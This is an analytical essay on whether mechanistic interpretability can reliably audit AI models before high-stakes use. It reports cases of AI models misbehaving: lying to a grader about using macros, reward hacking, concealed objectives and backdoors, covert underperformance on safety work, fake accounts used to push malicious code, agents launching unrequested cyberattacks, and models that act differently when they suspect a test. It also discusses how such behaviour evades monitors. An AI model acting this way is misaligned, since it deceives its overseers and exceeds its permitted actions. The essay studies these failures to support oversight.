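Some entries further down the list closely match the slow puzzles. One is to retrain an Inception network, saving copies along the way, to see whether curve detectors form suddenly. Another is to test whether superposition disappears in a small language model whose MLP has 100 times as many neurons as its residual stream has dimensions. Researchers have made clear progress on at least one entry, the question of why networks choose particular frequencies for modular addition, which He and colleagues answered for a simple network in 2026.

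The list became outdated long before people finished it. It doesn't mention SAEs, which soon became the field's main tool. When the AI safety organisation Apollo Research published its own project ideas about a year and a half later, it said that many of Nanda's problems no longer reflected what some researchers considered the frontier. Problems that nobody cares about any more still count as open, so any rate of progress based on the list is too low.

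*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, from January 2025, has broader entries. Comparing its headings with the open problems in the November 2026 survey by Barez and colleagues gives a rough check on the 22 months in between:

| Open in January 2025 | Closest open problem in November 2026 |
|---|---|
| Methods for dividing up networks lack solid theoretical foundations | Whether an interpretation can be objectively true |
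| Checking descriptions and building benchmarks | Evaluation and benchmarking |
| Predicting behaviour in new situations | Whether explanations generalise |
| Studying a broader range of models | Whether methods transfer beyond transformers |

None of these four has closed, which isn't surprising because a heading such as "benchmarks" covers a whole area of research, where people can make a lot of progress without ever finishing. Sharkey and colleagues were setting an agenda, so their list helps show what researchers still worry about but is nearly useless for estimating a rate of progress. Future lists would be easier to score if researchers stated what result would close each entry.

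### Tools moved faster than concepts

All these counts measure explanations, and they miss most of what improved. Between October 2023 and May 2024, Anthropic's largest published dictionary grew from 131,072 latents to 34 million. This is a 260-fold increase, or about one doubling a month. (That pace didn't last. The SAEs that Zhuo and colleagues trained on a mixture-of-experts model in 2026 had about a million latents.)

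Some methods also became cheaper, such as Arora and colleagues' way of ranking neurons.

Automated labelling improved too. GPT-4's explanations of neurons had mostly been poor in 2023, but by July 2024 a team at Anthropic was using Claude to measure a latent's sensitivity, which is how often it fires when the expected concept is present. Researchers had found this difficult to check by hand because it requires finding the concept in a large, ordinary sample of text. They usually tested specificity instead, by looking at the text on which a latent fires and checking whether the concept was there.

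The team had Claude read 160,000 snippets of text for each of four concepts and rate the concept's relevance from 0 to 10. Different versions of Claude mostly agreed with each other and with human spot checks, but the sample contained too few mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge to test the latent for it.

For the other three concepts, the team found that the latents didn't perfectly match their labels, and saw some evidence that several latents together represent a broad topic. A better tool had quickly produced a better measurement, but researchers again had to ask what a single latent represents.

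Progress on that question has been much slower. In 2022, *Toy Models of Superposition* defined a linear representation as one where features correspond to directions. Olah wrote in the July 2024 notes that this definition had confused the claim that each feature is one-dimensional with the claim that features add together and that making a feature more intense simply scales its vector. He considered the second claim much more important, because most interpretability methods could still work if features were multidimensional, but if vectors don't add and scale like this, even what the weights mean becomes an open question again.

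This was conceptual progress, because researchers now knew which assumption to worry about. But Olah wasn't confident that the new definition would last either. Dictionaries grew 260-fold without anyone settling what their entries were supposed to match, and more than two years later the question is still open.

Researchers have named five of these puzzles since March 2020 and resolved one, so the number of open puzzles has grown even as the tools improved. Better tools can make this record look worse, since two of the four still open arose only because SAEs worked.

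## What high-stakes assurance would require, and what interpretability delivers now

Somebody deciding whether to rely on an AI system needs enough evidence for that one decision, not solutions to all of these puzzles. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, points out that opacity already keeps AI out of some financial and safety-critical work, because developers can't fully limit what a model does and a few mistakes could be very harmful. Opacity is a legal barrier in mortgage decisions, because lenders must be able to explain them. *Accelerating AI Interpretability To Promote U.S. Technological Leadership*, a policy memo from the Federation of American Scientists, recommends that US agencies favour interpretable systems when they buy AI for high-stakes uses, but acknowledges that ranking systems by interpretability is difficult at present.

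### Four standards of evidence

Evidence from inside a model can support four kinds of claim, which get harder to establish down the table:

| Standard | What would meet it | Main puzzle in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Suggest a hypothesis | An internal reading points to a cause, and somebody confirms it by other means | None |
| Find a known kind of flaw | A detector catches new cases of something researchers already have examples of | Which parts to divide a network into, once conditions change |
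| Find unknown flaws reliably | Auditors nearly always find flaws that nobody described to them | Which parts to use, and whether their labels are right |
| Show that a flaw is absent | An argument covers everything the network could do | What the tools leave unexplained |

A tool that only has to suggest hypotheses can be wrong often and still be useful, as long as somebody checks them. Polysemantic neurons and misleading labels waste some of the checker's time, but they don't prevent the work.

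Detecting a known kind of flaw doesn't require agreement on what a network's parts are, because a linear probe can learn from labelled examples which direction in the network's activations to use. But if nobody knows what that direction represents, we can't tell whether the probe will still work on a new kind of input.

To find flaws that nobody has described, a researcher needs a dependable list of things to inspect. Two SAEs trained on the same data give different lists, and researchers still dispute how many neurons have a single readable meaning. (Branch specialization blocks none of the four standards, although a map of which neurons work together would shorten the search.)

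Unexplained activity matters most when researchers try to show that a network doesn't have a particular flaw. They can demonstrate a flaw they have found without understanding the rest of the network, but ruling one out requires a claim about the whole network, including the part that nobody can explain.

A dangerous feature, like the coffee shops in Olah's example, can be too rare to affect the average error much. If a secret trigger is active on one token in a million and accounts for a tenth of the variance on that token, its share of the total variance is about one in ten million. A dictionary that missed the trigger would therefore have almost the same reconstruction score as one that captured it.

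Even a tool that explained every activation would cover only the inputs somebody had tried. A model that would seize an opportunity if one arose needn't represent a plan to do so beforehand. Showing that a model would never behave this way therefore requires reasoning about inputs nobody has run. The proofs about networks trained on S₅ did this kind of reasoning, but the networks were tiny and the proofs succeeded for only some of them.

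### Clues from inside commercial models

Interpretability is already useful for suggesting hypotheses. In 2025, Anthropic researchers traced circuits in Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing its MLPs with a learned dictionary and drawing "attribution graphs" showing which entries influenced which others. One graph showed the model planning a rhyme. At the end of a couplet's first line, it already represented "rabbit" as a possible last word for the second line.

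The researchers said the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Even for a short prompt, understanding a graph could take a person hours. The published examples come from the successful quarter, so they show what the method can do when it works. A success rate of about a quarter is decent for generating ideas, but it would be far too low for ruling out a suspected problem in a model.

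*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) replaced the SAE's dictionary with ordinary language. One copy of the model receives a single activation and writes a short description of it. A second, shortened copy reads the description and tries to rebuild the activation. The two copies are trained to make the rebuilt activation as close as possible to the original, which is also the target for SAEs.

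The descriptions preserve 60–80% of the variance, so these natural language autoencoders (NLAs) also leave some of it unexplained. The descriptions also contain false claims. Given text about Korean royal records, an NLA named a historical source that the text didn't mention. Claims were more reliable when they concerned broad themes rather than details, and when they recurred across neighbouring tokens. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training while reconstruction improved, which is another case where a reconstruction score doesn't measure something important.

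An NLA's descriptions can be unreliable and still provide useful leads. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. In one case, the NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian well before the reply, and even before the word "vodka" in the prompt. The team suspected that some training examples had prompts translated into English but replies left in the original language. They looked for such examples and found them.

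Another case from the same audit shows how easily the NLA's descriptions could mislead. The model had to solve an arithmetic problem with a software tool that the testers had rigged to return 492. It reported the correct answer, 491, without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions referred to deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. The team concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy rather than planned to deceive. An attribution graph supported the explanation that the model had worked out 491 in advance and relied on that more than on the tool's output.

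Anthropic also used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Mythos Preview. In one training transcript, the model was told not to use macros, a kind of programming shortcut. It used one anyway and added a line to its code stating that it hadn't. The NLA's descriptions characterized this line as a trick to mislead the grader, although the model's written output contained no such reasoning.

Nobody can check that reading directly, but a toy experiment makes it more credible. Opus 4.6 had to give an odd number, but its instructions revealed that even numbers would earn a reward. It almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited the NLA's description to say that even numbers earned a penalty, turned the edit into a steering vector, and applied that vector to a single token. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random vector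 had less effect.

### Detecting flaws of a known kind

Tools for detecting known flaws can be simple and need little compute. Goodfire trained probes to recognise reward hacking, in which a model earns its training reward by cheating instead of doing the task. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) reports a clear internal signal that accompanies the cheating and can be monitored efficiently in real time.

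Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, asked whether single neurons could do such jobs without any further training or labelled examples. They chose neurons by looking at the passages that activated them, their automated descriptions and what they contributed to the output. Then they compared the neurons with other methods:

| Task | How neurons did |
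|---|---|
| Detecting harmful text | Generally better than keyword or similarity search, usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples |
| Steering a model | About as well as trained methods |
| Auditing finetuned models | Helped an auditor find hidden behaviours |

These are respectable results for parts that most researchers had given up on, and the comparison with trained classifiers makes them more credible. The auditing method compares each neuron in the finetuned model with the same neuron in the original, so it suits flaws that finetuning introduced. A flaw already in the original model could look the same in both.

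Shone and Dunlap also examined models that other researchers had trained to "unlearn" hazardous knowledge about hacking. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. A model's failure to answer a dangerous question therefore does not prove that the knowledge is absent.

Success on a known flaw can also be fragile. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied an AI agent that browses websites and sometimes tries to use a search box or button that doesn't exist. A probe could predict these mistakes before the agent wrote anything, ranking a random mistake above a random valid action 80% of the time.

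About 33% of the agent's actions were mistakes. Steering along the probe's direction corrected 85% of them but broke 7% of the valid actions. Steering all of 1,000 actions would reduce the number of errors from 326 to about 96, but roughly half of those would be new errors caused by the steering. That would be a big improvement for a shopping assistant but perhaps an unacceptable trade for a system that controls equipment.

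When the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the available actions, the steering lost much of its effect. They also searched for the components responsible, but their best intervention on attention heads and MLP layers fixed only 8.9% of the mistakes. They could detect the flaw and often correct it, but because they didn't understand it, they had no good way to predict when the correction would stop working.

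Backdoors, hidden behaviours that a secret trigger switches on, pose a similar problem. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models by steering. The steering direction came from six questions that Anthropic had used to build probes for detecting such models, and it worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a user wouldn't know the trigger. This doesn't show that Anthropic's probes fail at detection, which is easier than repair.

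### How many hidden flaws a method would have to find

To measure how well a method finds unknown flaws, researchers can plant flaws in models and ask auditors who don't know what they are to find them. Suppose the method finds a planted flaw with probability $r$. The chance that it succeeds in $n$ independent trials without a miss is $r^n$. To support a detection rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence, a perfect record has to be so long that a method with a rate of 99% or lower would achieve it at most 5% of the time:

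$$0.99^n \le 0.05$$

The smallest number that works is 299, since $0.99^{299}$ is just under 0.05. The requirement grows quickly with the standard:

| Detection rate to support | Trials needed without a miss |
|---|---|
| 90% | 29 |
| 99% | 299 |
| 99.9% | 2,995 |

Neel Nanda has suggested that "highly reliable" might mean about a 99.9% chance of stopping a catastrophic outcome. Even for a 99% success rate, a single miss would increase the number of trials needed to 473.

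A method that flagged every model as flawed would pass this test, so researchers also need to test it on clean models. They would need another 299 trials, all without a false alarm, to support a claim that the false-alarm rate is below 1%.

The trials also have to be independent. If researchers made all 299 flawed models with ten recipes, and models from the same recipe were equally hard to audit, they would effectively have ten trials. Ten successes out of ten support a detection rate of only about 74%.

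The biggest difficulty is that a real flaw may not resemble any planted one. If half of real flaws resemble the planted ones, and the method finds 99% of those but only 10% of the others, it finds 54.5% of real flaws overall. The 299 trials don't show how many real flaws are unlike the planted ones, or how often the method would find them.

The detection rate makes a large difference to what a clean result means. If a model had a 10% chance of a serious flaw before the audit, and the method never gives false alarms, a clean result at 99% detection reduces that chance to about 0.1%. At 54.5% detection, the chance falls only to 4.8%.

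### A hidden objective, audited twice

The best-known test of this kind is an auditing game that Anthropic ran in 2025. Samuel Marks and colleagues trained a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku to aim for high scores from reward models, which grade a model's answers during training. They first trained it on documents about a fictional Oxford study that listed 52 biases in reward models. One was scoring recipes higher if they included chocolate, and another was scoring answers lower if they told people to see a doctor. Further training taught the model to act on 47 of the biases and to conceal why.

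Four teams then tried to work out what was wrong. Three had access to the model's weights and training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only send the model prompts, and it failed. The result was impressive, but three successes out of three support only a detection rate of at least about 37%, at 95% confidence. Even that figure assumes the teams audited three different flaws, when they all audited the same one.

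It was also unclear how much the interpretability tools had contributed beyond the training data. In a later experiment, AI auditors using an SAE could find the objective only if the SAE's training text included the fictional study. The SAE may mainly have been a complicated way to search for documents that revealed the objective.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran a new version of the game in 2026 with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the auditor. This time they trained both the SAE and the NLA on ordinary text that didn't include the study. The NLA helped auditors find the root cause even without access to the training data. A typical successful auditor got the model to put chocolate in a recipe, read the NLA's descriptions, and found the behaviour labelled as a known bias of reward models. The SAE had latents for individual biases, such as adding chocolate, but not for the idea that connected them.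 It didn't reliably help auditors in any version of the experiment.

This is progress towards finding unknown flaws, because nobody told the auditors to look for reward-model bias. But the result has limits. The NLA started as a copy of the flawed model, so it indirectly contained information about the study. The output of an NLA trained on a later layer never mentioned reward models, and an auditor of an unfamiliar model wouldn't know which layer to choose. The team had also changed the grading rules to give credit for evidence from the model's internals, which was reasonable but makes the results hard to compare with earlier ones.

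In one version, auditors could search only the early training data, which contained the fictional documents. They did very well with a simple search, and the NLA added nothing. Interpretability helped most when the auditors lacked better evidence.

### How a developer argues that a flaw is absent

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) is an example of an argument for high-stakes use. One of its main claims is that "unknown severe pervasive misalignment" is very unlikely, meaning that Anthropic's models almost certainly don't have unnoticed dangerous goals that affect their behaviour everywhere. Anthropic supports this with four smaller claims, based on its experience with earlier models, its experiments with deliberately bad training, how it trained these models, and its assessment of their alignment.

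None of the four requires anyone to understand the network's whole computation. That is reasonable, since nobody has that understanding, but it makes the conclusion a judgement about probability. Anthropic acknowledges that models may recognise tests more often than it believes, and that some flaws that appear only in certain contexts may be harder to find and more harmful than it expects. It also relies on monitoring and restrictions to reduce the damage if a model turns out to be misaligned.

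Outside scrutiny of the argument was limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed it for the evaluator METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They describe their review as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's own report. They could judge whether the evidence described there supported Anthropic's conclusions, but they couldn't repeat the audits. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it made no redactions and the reviewers' conclusions didn't change.

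### When models recognise the test

Most evidence about a model's safety still comes from watching what it does in tests. This works less well if the model recognises a test and behaves differently. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. If a model behaves well in such a test, its developers can't easily tell whether it would also behave well when it believed the consequences were real.

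The report's broader concern is monitorability, or how well monitors can catch a system doing something undesirable. Developers commonly use one AI model to review another's actions and written reasoning. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill et al., 2026), the technical report behind AISI's findings, concludes that many of the properties monitorability depends on are weakening, some faster than AISI had anticipated.

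An accident during AISI's testing in July shows why a model's written reasoning isn't enough. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving harmful code. AISI researchers then recreated the situation in simulations. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) found that the model often reasoned, with invalid justifications, that its targets were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people.

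Newer models behaved better, but XenoSpectrum reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. Training may have improved, or the models may have recognised that they were being tested. A good internal measurement could settle this kind of dispute, which is a strong argument for interpretability.

*Neurons for Desperation* describes neurons in Claude that fire when a situation looks like a test. When an Anthropic team suppressed these neurons, Claude behaved worse, so at least some of its good behaviour in those tests depended on recognising that it was being tested.

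Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to check whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested without saying so. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the transcript if the NLA description of any of them mentioned a test. This happened in 2 of 50 transcripts of ordinary coding sessions. It happened in more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of the 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in writing. When they rewrote prompts to be more realistic, the rate tended to fall, as it should if the measure tracks something real.

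On a test of whether the model would resort to blackmail, however, the NLA found less suspicion than the model had expressed in writing. The written suspicions took up a small part of a long answer, and the randomly chosen tokens mostly fell outside them. Even the NLA's descriptions of tokens next to the written suspicion didn't mention it. The tool often missed suspicion that the researchers knew was present, so its failure to find any elsewhere is poor evidence that a model suspects nothing.

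Anthropic included a related measurement in its system card for Mythos 5.2, the document that describes a model's abilities and risks at release. An investigator with interpretability tools examined each audit transcript, and a judge scored it from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or higher meant the internal readings connected awareness of being tested to a concrete choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 reached this level in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models.

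The 43% is compatible with AISI's 96%, since a model can consider that something may be a test without acting on the thought. But cheema objects that the system card has almost nothing on how the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or by how much. Someone deciding whether to trust the audit needs this information. The audit is still useful if the model was only slightly more polite in that 43% of transcripts, but close to worthless if it was holding back from sabotage.

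### How much understanding is enough?

Given these results, researchers disagree about what interpretability should aim for. Critics were already arguing in 2023 that listing all of a model's features, known as enumerative safety, could never prove a model safe. The same feature for guns may help a model commit violence or recognise a weapon in a photograph. Dangerous abilities such as hacking come from combinations of harmless parts. A model can also look up instructions, such as a recipe, that no list of its features would include.

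Defenders of enumeration can answer that nobody has to label a feature good or bad in isolation. The NLA's mention of reward-model bias was suspicious because it appeared while the model was adding chocolate to a recipe, and an auditor with a complete account of how features connect could look for whole patterns like this. This is a good answer to the point about guns, but researchers don't even have a complete list of features, let alone a complete account of how they connect. Such an account also wouldn't help with instructions that a model finds later.

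Nanda draws a more moderate conclusion. In 2025 he argued that interpretability won't reliably find deception in advanced AI, and that people who recommend it for this hold it to a lower standard than behavioural tests. Those tests have serious flaws, but interpretability tools also miss things, nobody has a correct answer to check their results against, and failing to find deception is little evidence that it is absent. Nanda once believed that interpretability was the only realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. He now sees it as one of several safeguards, and he is more hopeful about using it to show that a model is misaligned than to rule out misalignment.

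A layer adds the most protection when it fails in different cases from the others. Suppose a probe and a model that reads the written reasoning each miss 10% of attacks. Together they miss only 1% if their failures are independent, but still 10% if they miss the same attacks. A probe that needs little compute can also run all the time and, when it fires, trigger a slower check that needs more.

The best reply to Nanda is that behavioural and internal evidence fail in different ways. A model that recognises tests makes behavioural evidence look too good, while there is no particular reason to expect gaps in a dictionary to hide the worst flaws. Internal evidence could therefore deserve more weight than its average accuracy suggests. But this advantage could disappear if developers trained models against their interpretability tools, because training might favour whatever the tools couldn't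 detect. Nanda lists such obfuscation among his reasons for doubt. He also makes an exception for breakthroughs by AI researchers, whose effects he finds very hard to predict.

Google DeepMind's "pragmatic" programme, which Nanda helped to develop, applies this outlook to choosing research. Researchers start with a safety problem, find a measurable task that can stand in for it, and try the simplest method first. They use a more complicated interpretability tool only if it does better. DeepMind's own tests, in which a linear probe beat SAEs at detecting harmful prompts, show why this comparison is valuable. So does the fact that trained classifiers usually beat hand-picked neurons.

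But researchers can build a stand-in task only for a flaw they can imagine, so the programme is well suited to known flaws and could neglect the unfamiliar ones that worry people most. A pragmatist can reply that hidden-objective games are measurable tasks too, and that NLAs did well in one without any theory of what a feature is. This reply is persuasive about finding flaws, but no number of games would show that a flaw is absent.

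Leo Gao of OpenAI, who worked on the weight-sparse transformers, defends the ambitious alternative of fully understanding how networks work. Barez and colleagues treat the two programmes as separate research orientations, with different goals and trade-offs. Gao argues that some explanations are hard to tell apart from the outside. For example, a model may behave well because it is honest or because it is scheming. Understanding the mechanism could distinguish the two, and that understanding is more likely to carry over to future models than a detector tuned to today's failures. Researchers have also made progress towards this goal by finding smaller circuits and testing them more strictly.

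Critics can reply that this goal is extremely far away, as Hilton's estimate implies, and that partial understanding can create false confidence. Even so, Gao's programme is the only one of these that aims directly to show that a flaw is absent. But its most readable networks need far more computing power than ordinary ones of the same ability, so for now nobody would use the most understandable models for high-stakes work.

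## Whether interpretability can mature in time

Interpretability can inform decisions about AI only if it improves before people have to make them. In April 2025 Amodei, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, described a race between interpretability and the growing abilities of AI models. He wrote that very powerful AI, which he calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", might arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. Anthropic's goal for 2027 was that interpretability "can reliably detect most model problems". He also said he would bet strongly that researchers would have an "MRI for AI", a reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced models, within five to ten years.

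If powerful AI came in 2027 and the MRI in 2030, the earliest date in his bet, people would have to manage without the MRI for three years. The 2027 goal of detecting most problems was less demanding, since a tool that meets it can still miss the worst problem.

Amodei proposed three ways to close the gap. He wanted more people, including neuroscientists, to work on interpretability, and he urged Google DeepMind and OpenAI to put more resources into it. He wanted governments to make companies disclose how they test their models, but not to mandate interpretability tests, because nobody yet knew what such a law should require. And he wanted to keep advanced chips from China, so that democracies could build a lead of a year or two and use part of it to work on interpretability.

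Even a two-year delay would move a 2027 arrival only to 2029, still before the earliest date for the MRI. But 2026 or 2027 was his earliest date for powerful AI, not necessarily his best guess, and he thought every partial advance would help.

### What Anthropic has said since

By September 2026, Amodei wanted the industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) argues for this partly because AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors. The other reason is that a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks that nobody asked for and tried to hack the program that graded their work. Amodei thought an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026), he hopes the time would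 improve interpretability, day-to-day operations, alignment training and testing.

Olson (2026), in *Anthropic's AI apocalypse warning is much too weak*, quotes the same essay's admission that researchers understand only "a tiny fraction" of what happens inside their models. Vonk (2026), in *Anthropic wants to slow AI down*, reports that Amodei compares current methods to an fMRI scan of a brain, says they don't always give a clear answer, and thinks one to two years of focused effort could improve them a great deal.

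One to two years from September 2026 is late 2027 to late 2028, so the 2027 goal is still possible, but with little time to spare. Understanding only a tiny fraction of a model doesn't rule out meeting the goal, because auditors have found a hidden objective without understanding most of the network. The harder requirement is that detection work "reliably". Supporting a 99% detection rate would take about 299 independent successes in a row, and the published auditing games have produced only a handful.

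### Forecasts of different things

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published a much shorter timeline in November 2026. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027. They define this as roughly the point when a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI.

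Others have given dates for other milestones. Digg's *Shane Legg gives "Minimal AGI" before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026) reports an estimate from Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind. The Free Press Journal's *"It's Soon"* (2026) gives an estimate for AGI from another co-founder, Demis Hassabis, who uses the term for a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. OpenAI has set itself a target in *Research acceleration* (2026).

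| Who | Milestone | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues | Superhuman AI researcher | Likely in 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues | AI that beats top experts at virtually all tasks | 35–65% chance before 2028 |
| Legg | "Minimal AGI" | Over 50% before 2028, provisionally 65% |
| Hassabis | The full range of human cognitive abilities | Two to three years from October 2026 |
| OpenAI | Automated AI researcher | Target of March 2028 |

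These dates are close together, but they shouldn't be averaged, and none of them is a deadline for interpretability. A hospital might rely on AI for a dangerous decision well before any of these milestones. A company that lets an AI design its successor is also making a high-stakes decision, possibly before the public has seen either model. The arrival of automated AI researchers matters most for the company's decision.

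The AI Futures dates also vary by method, from February 2027 to mid-2028 across those Lifland and colleagues tried. Their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down by much. Less than three months before this update, even their most aggressive model gave less than a 4% chance of the acceleration they now think is happening. They wrote the update quickly and warned that it might contain errors. The dates could move later again, given how much the forecast changed in three months. But even mid-2028 is only about a year and a half away, which is little time for puzzles that have been open since 2020 and 2021.

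### How much AI speeds up research

A study by METR, an outside evaluator, influenced that forecast most. METR's staff spent eleven weeks working at Anthropic, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was likely improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025.

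The estimate rests mainly on an index that combines benchmark scores. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other methods of analysis gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gave 1.4. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one, 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7. AI alone would then have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one, the figure Lifland and colleagues use.

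Outsiders can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers, so it may not carry over to messier work.

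The study is evidence that AI models are improving faster than before. Its main limitation for interpretability is that it did not measure how fast people come to understand models.

There is some evidence that AI is also speeding up interpretability and alignment research. AI agents already label neurons and test the labels. Cammarata wants researchers to run such experiments "at agentic scale", and Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* reports promising results from the company's own research agents. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues had AI agents work as alignment researchers at Anthropic. The agents reduced ten measurable failures, including deception and sycophancy, in small open models, and their best methods beat ideas from 28 experienced researchers.

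### Where nobody can mark the answers

The agents in that experiment could measure each failure, try a fix and measure again. They had the kind of feedback that makes AI so effective in mathematics, where a proof is either right or wrong.

AI does much worse when it has to judge which research is worth doing. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked models to pick the better proposal in each of 92 pairs of safety research proposals. The best model agreed with the experts' labels 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. Random guessing would do at least as well as the best model about 4% of the time. Newer models haven't clearly improved. In a rerun Sarah Wang published in November 2026, two scored near chance and one below it.

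If people match the experts' labels only about three times in four, the labels are partly a matter of opinion, and a model's low score may partly reflect reasonable disagreement. But the same disagreement makes it harder to train a better model, because training needs a signal that people trust.

Weak judgement matters more when a project involves several choices. If a project needed five independent choices of this kind, someone who is right 77% of the time would get all five right 27% of the time, compared with 8% for someone who is right 60% of the time. AI can make up for this by trying many more projects, but only if somebody can recognise the successful ones.

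The slow puzzles differ in how easily an answer can be checked. AI might solve the branch puzzle quickly if someone asked it to, because anyone could check the result by counting neurons. An agent told to reduce an SAE's reconstruction error would also have a clear score, but it might improve that score while making the dictionary worse. And agents could divide a network into parts in many ways without settling which division was right.

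AI could help build the missing checks. Agents are well suited to planting hundreds of different flaws in models and auditing each model, because the work is tedious and has known answers. They might also turn explanations into proofs, as researchers did for networks trained on S₅. More capable AI mathematicians should help with this, though they can't remove the small, patternless errors that weaken proofs about larger networks.

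The researchers also have to be able to trust the work. OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) reports that one of the company's models did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. This kind of underperformance is hardest to notice when nobody knows what a good result looks like.

### Running the old rate faster

The histories of five puzzles gave an illustrative rate of one resolution in 19 puzzle-years, or about 0.053 a year. If AI makes research *m* times as fast, the chance that researchers solve a given puzzle within *t* years becomes

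$$P(t) = 1 - e^{-0.053\,m\,t}$$

Over two years, this gives:

| Speed of research | Chance of solving a given puzzle | Chance of solving all four open puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| As before | 10% | 0.01% |
| 2 times as fast | 19% | 0.1% |
| 10 times as fast | 65% | 18% |

The last column treats the puzzles as independent, which they aren't, and the base rate is too uncertain for any of these figures to be a forecast. The table still shows how large a speed-up would have to be. If the pace doubled, which is about what METR estimates for Anthropic's models, each puzzle would still be more likely than not to be open in two years.

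A tenfold speed-up would change the outlook, but research as a whole speeds up this much only if AI speeds up nearly every part of it. Thomas Kwa similarly argues that faster coding can raise output only so far if work other than writing code is a strict bottleneck, although others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. A commenter on his post describes being able to test more product ideas but finding good ones about as often as before.

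A standard formula captures a milder version of this. If AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times as fast and leaves the rest alone, the whole job speeds up by

$$m = \frac{1}{(1-p) + p/s}$$

Suppose that AI makes experiments ten times as fast, and that the rest of the work consists of finding the right concepts.

| Share of the work that AI makes ten times as fast | Overall speed-up | Chance of solving a given puzzle in two years |
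|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 17% |
| 80% | 3.6 times | 31% |
| 100% | 10 times | 65% |

If half the work is conceptual, even instant experiments could at most double the overall speed. This estimate may be too pessimistic, because concepts and experiments aren't separate stages. Researchers often get new ideas from odd results, so ten times as many results might bring more ideas. But they already had plenty of odd results about sparse autoencoders, and these revealed a long list of problems but didn't lead to an agreed definition of a feature.

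AI may itself become good at finding concepts. Someone who accepts the AI Futures forecast should expect this, since an AI that could replace the best human researchers would need good research judgement. But such an AI would be the system that people wanted interpretability to check, and they would have to trust its research before they had the tools to verify it.

### When both sides speed up

AI speeds up the development of new models too, so less time is left. Suppose that some dangerous ability is four years away at the old pace. If AI doubles the pace of everything, the ability arrives in two years, and interpretability makes four years' worth of progress by then, exactly as it would have without AI. Only the ratio between the two speeds matters:

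| Interpretability | Capabilities | Time left | Chance of solving a given puzzle first |
|---|---|---|---|
| As before | As before | 4 years | 19% |
| 2 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2 years | 19% |
| 10 times as fast | 10 times as fast | About 5 months | 19% |
| 2 times as fast | 10 times as fast | About 5 months | 4% |
| 10 times as fast | 2 times as fast | 2 years | 65% |

Capability research has an advantage because AI agents can use benchmarks to check whether a change worked. Interpretability also has an advantage, since many of its experiments are small, and a lab could choose to assign its best agents to that work first. How fast interpretability advances relative to capability research therefore depends partly on how companies choose to use their own models.

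They may also be slow to notice how fast AI is advancing. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automated research.

### The case that it will mature in time

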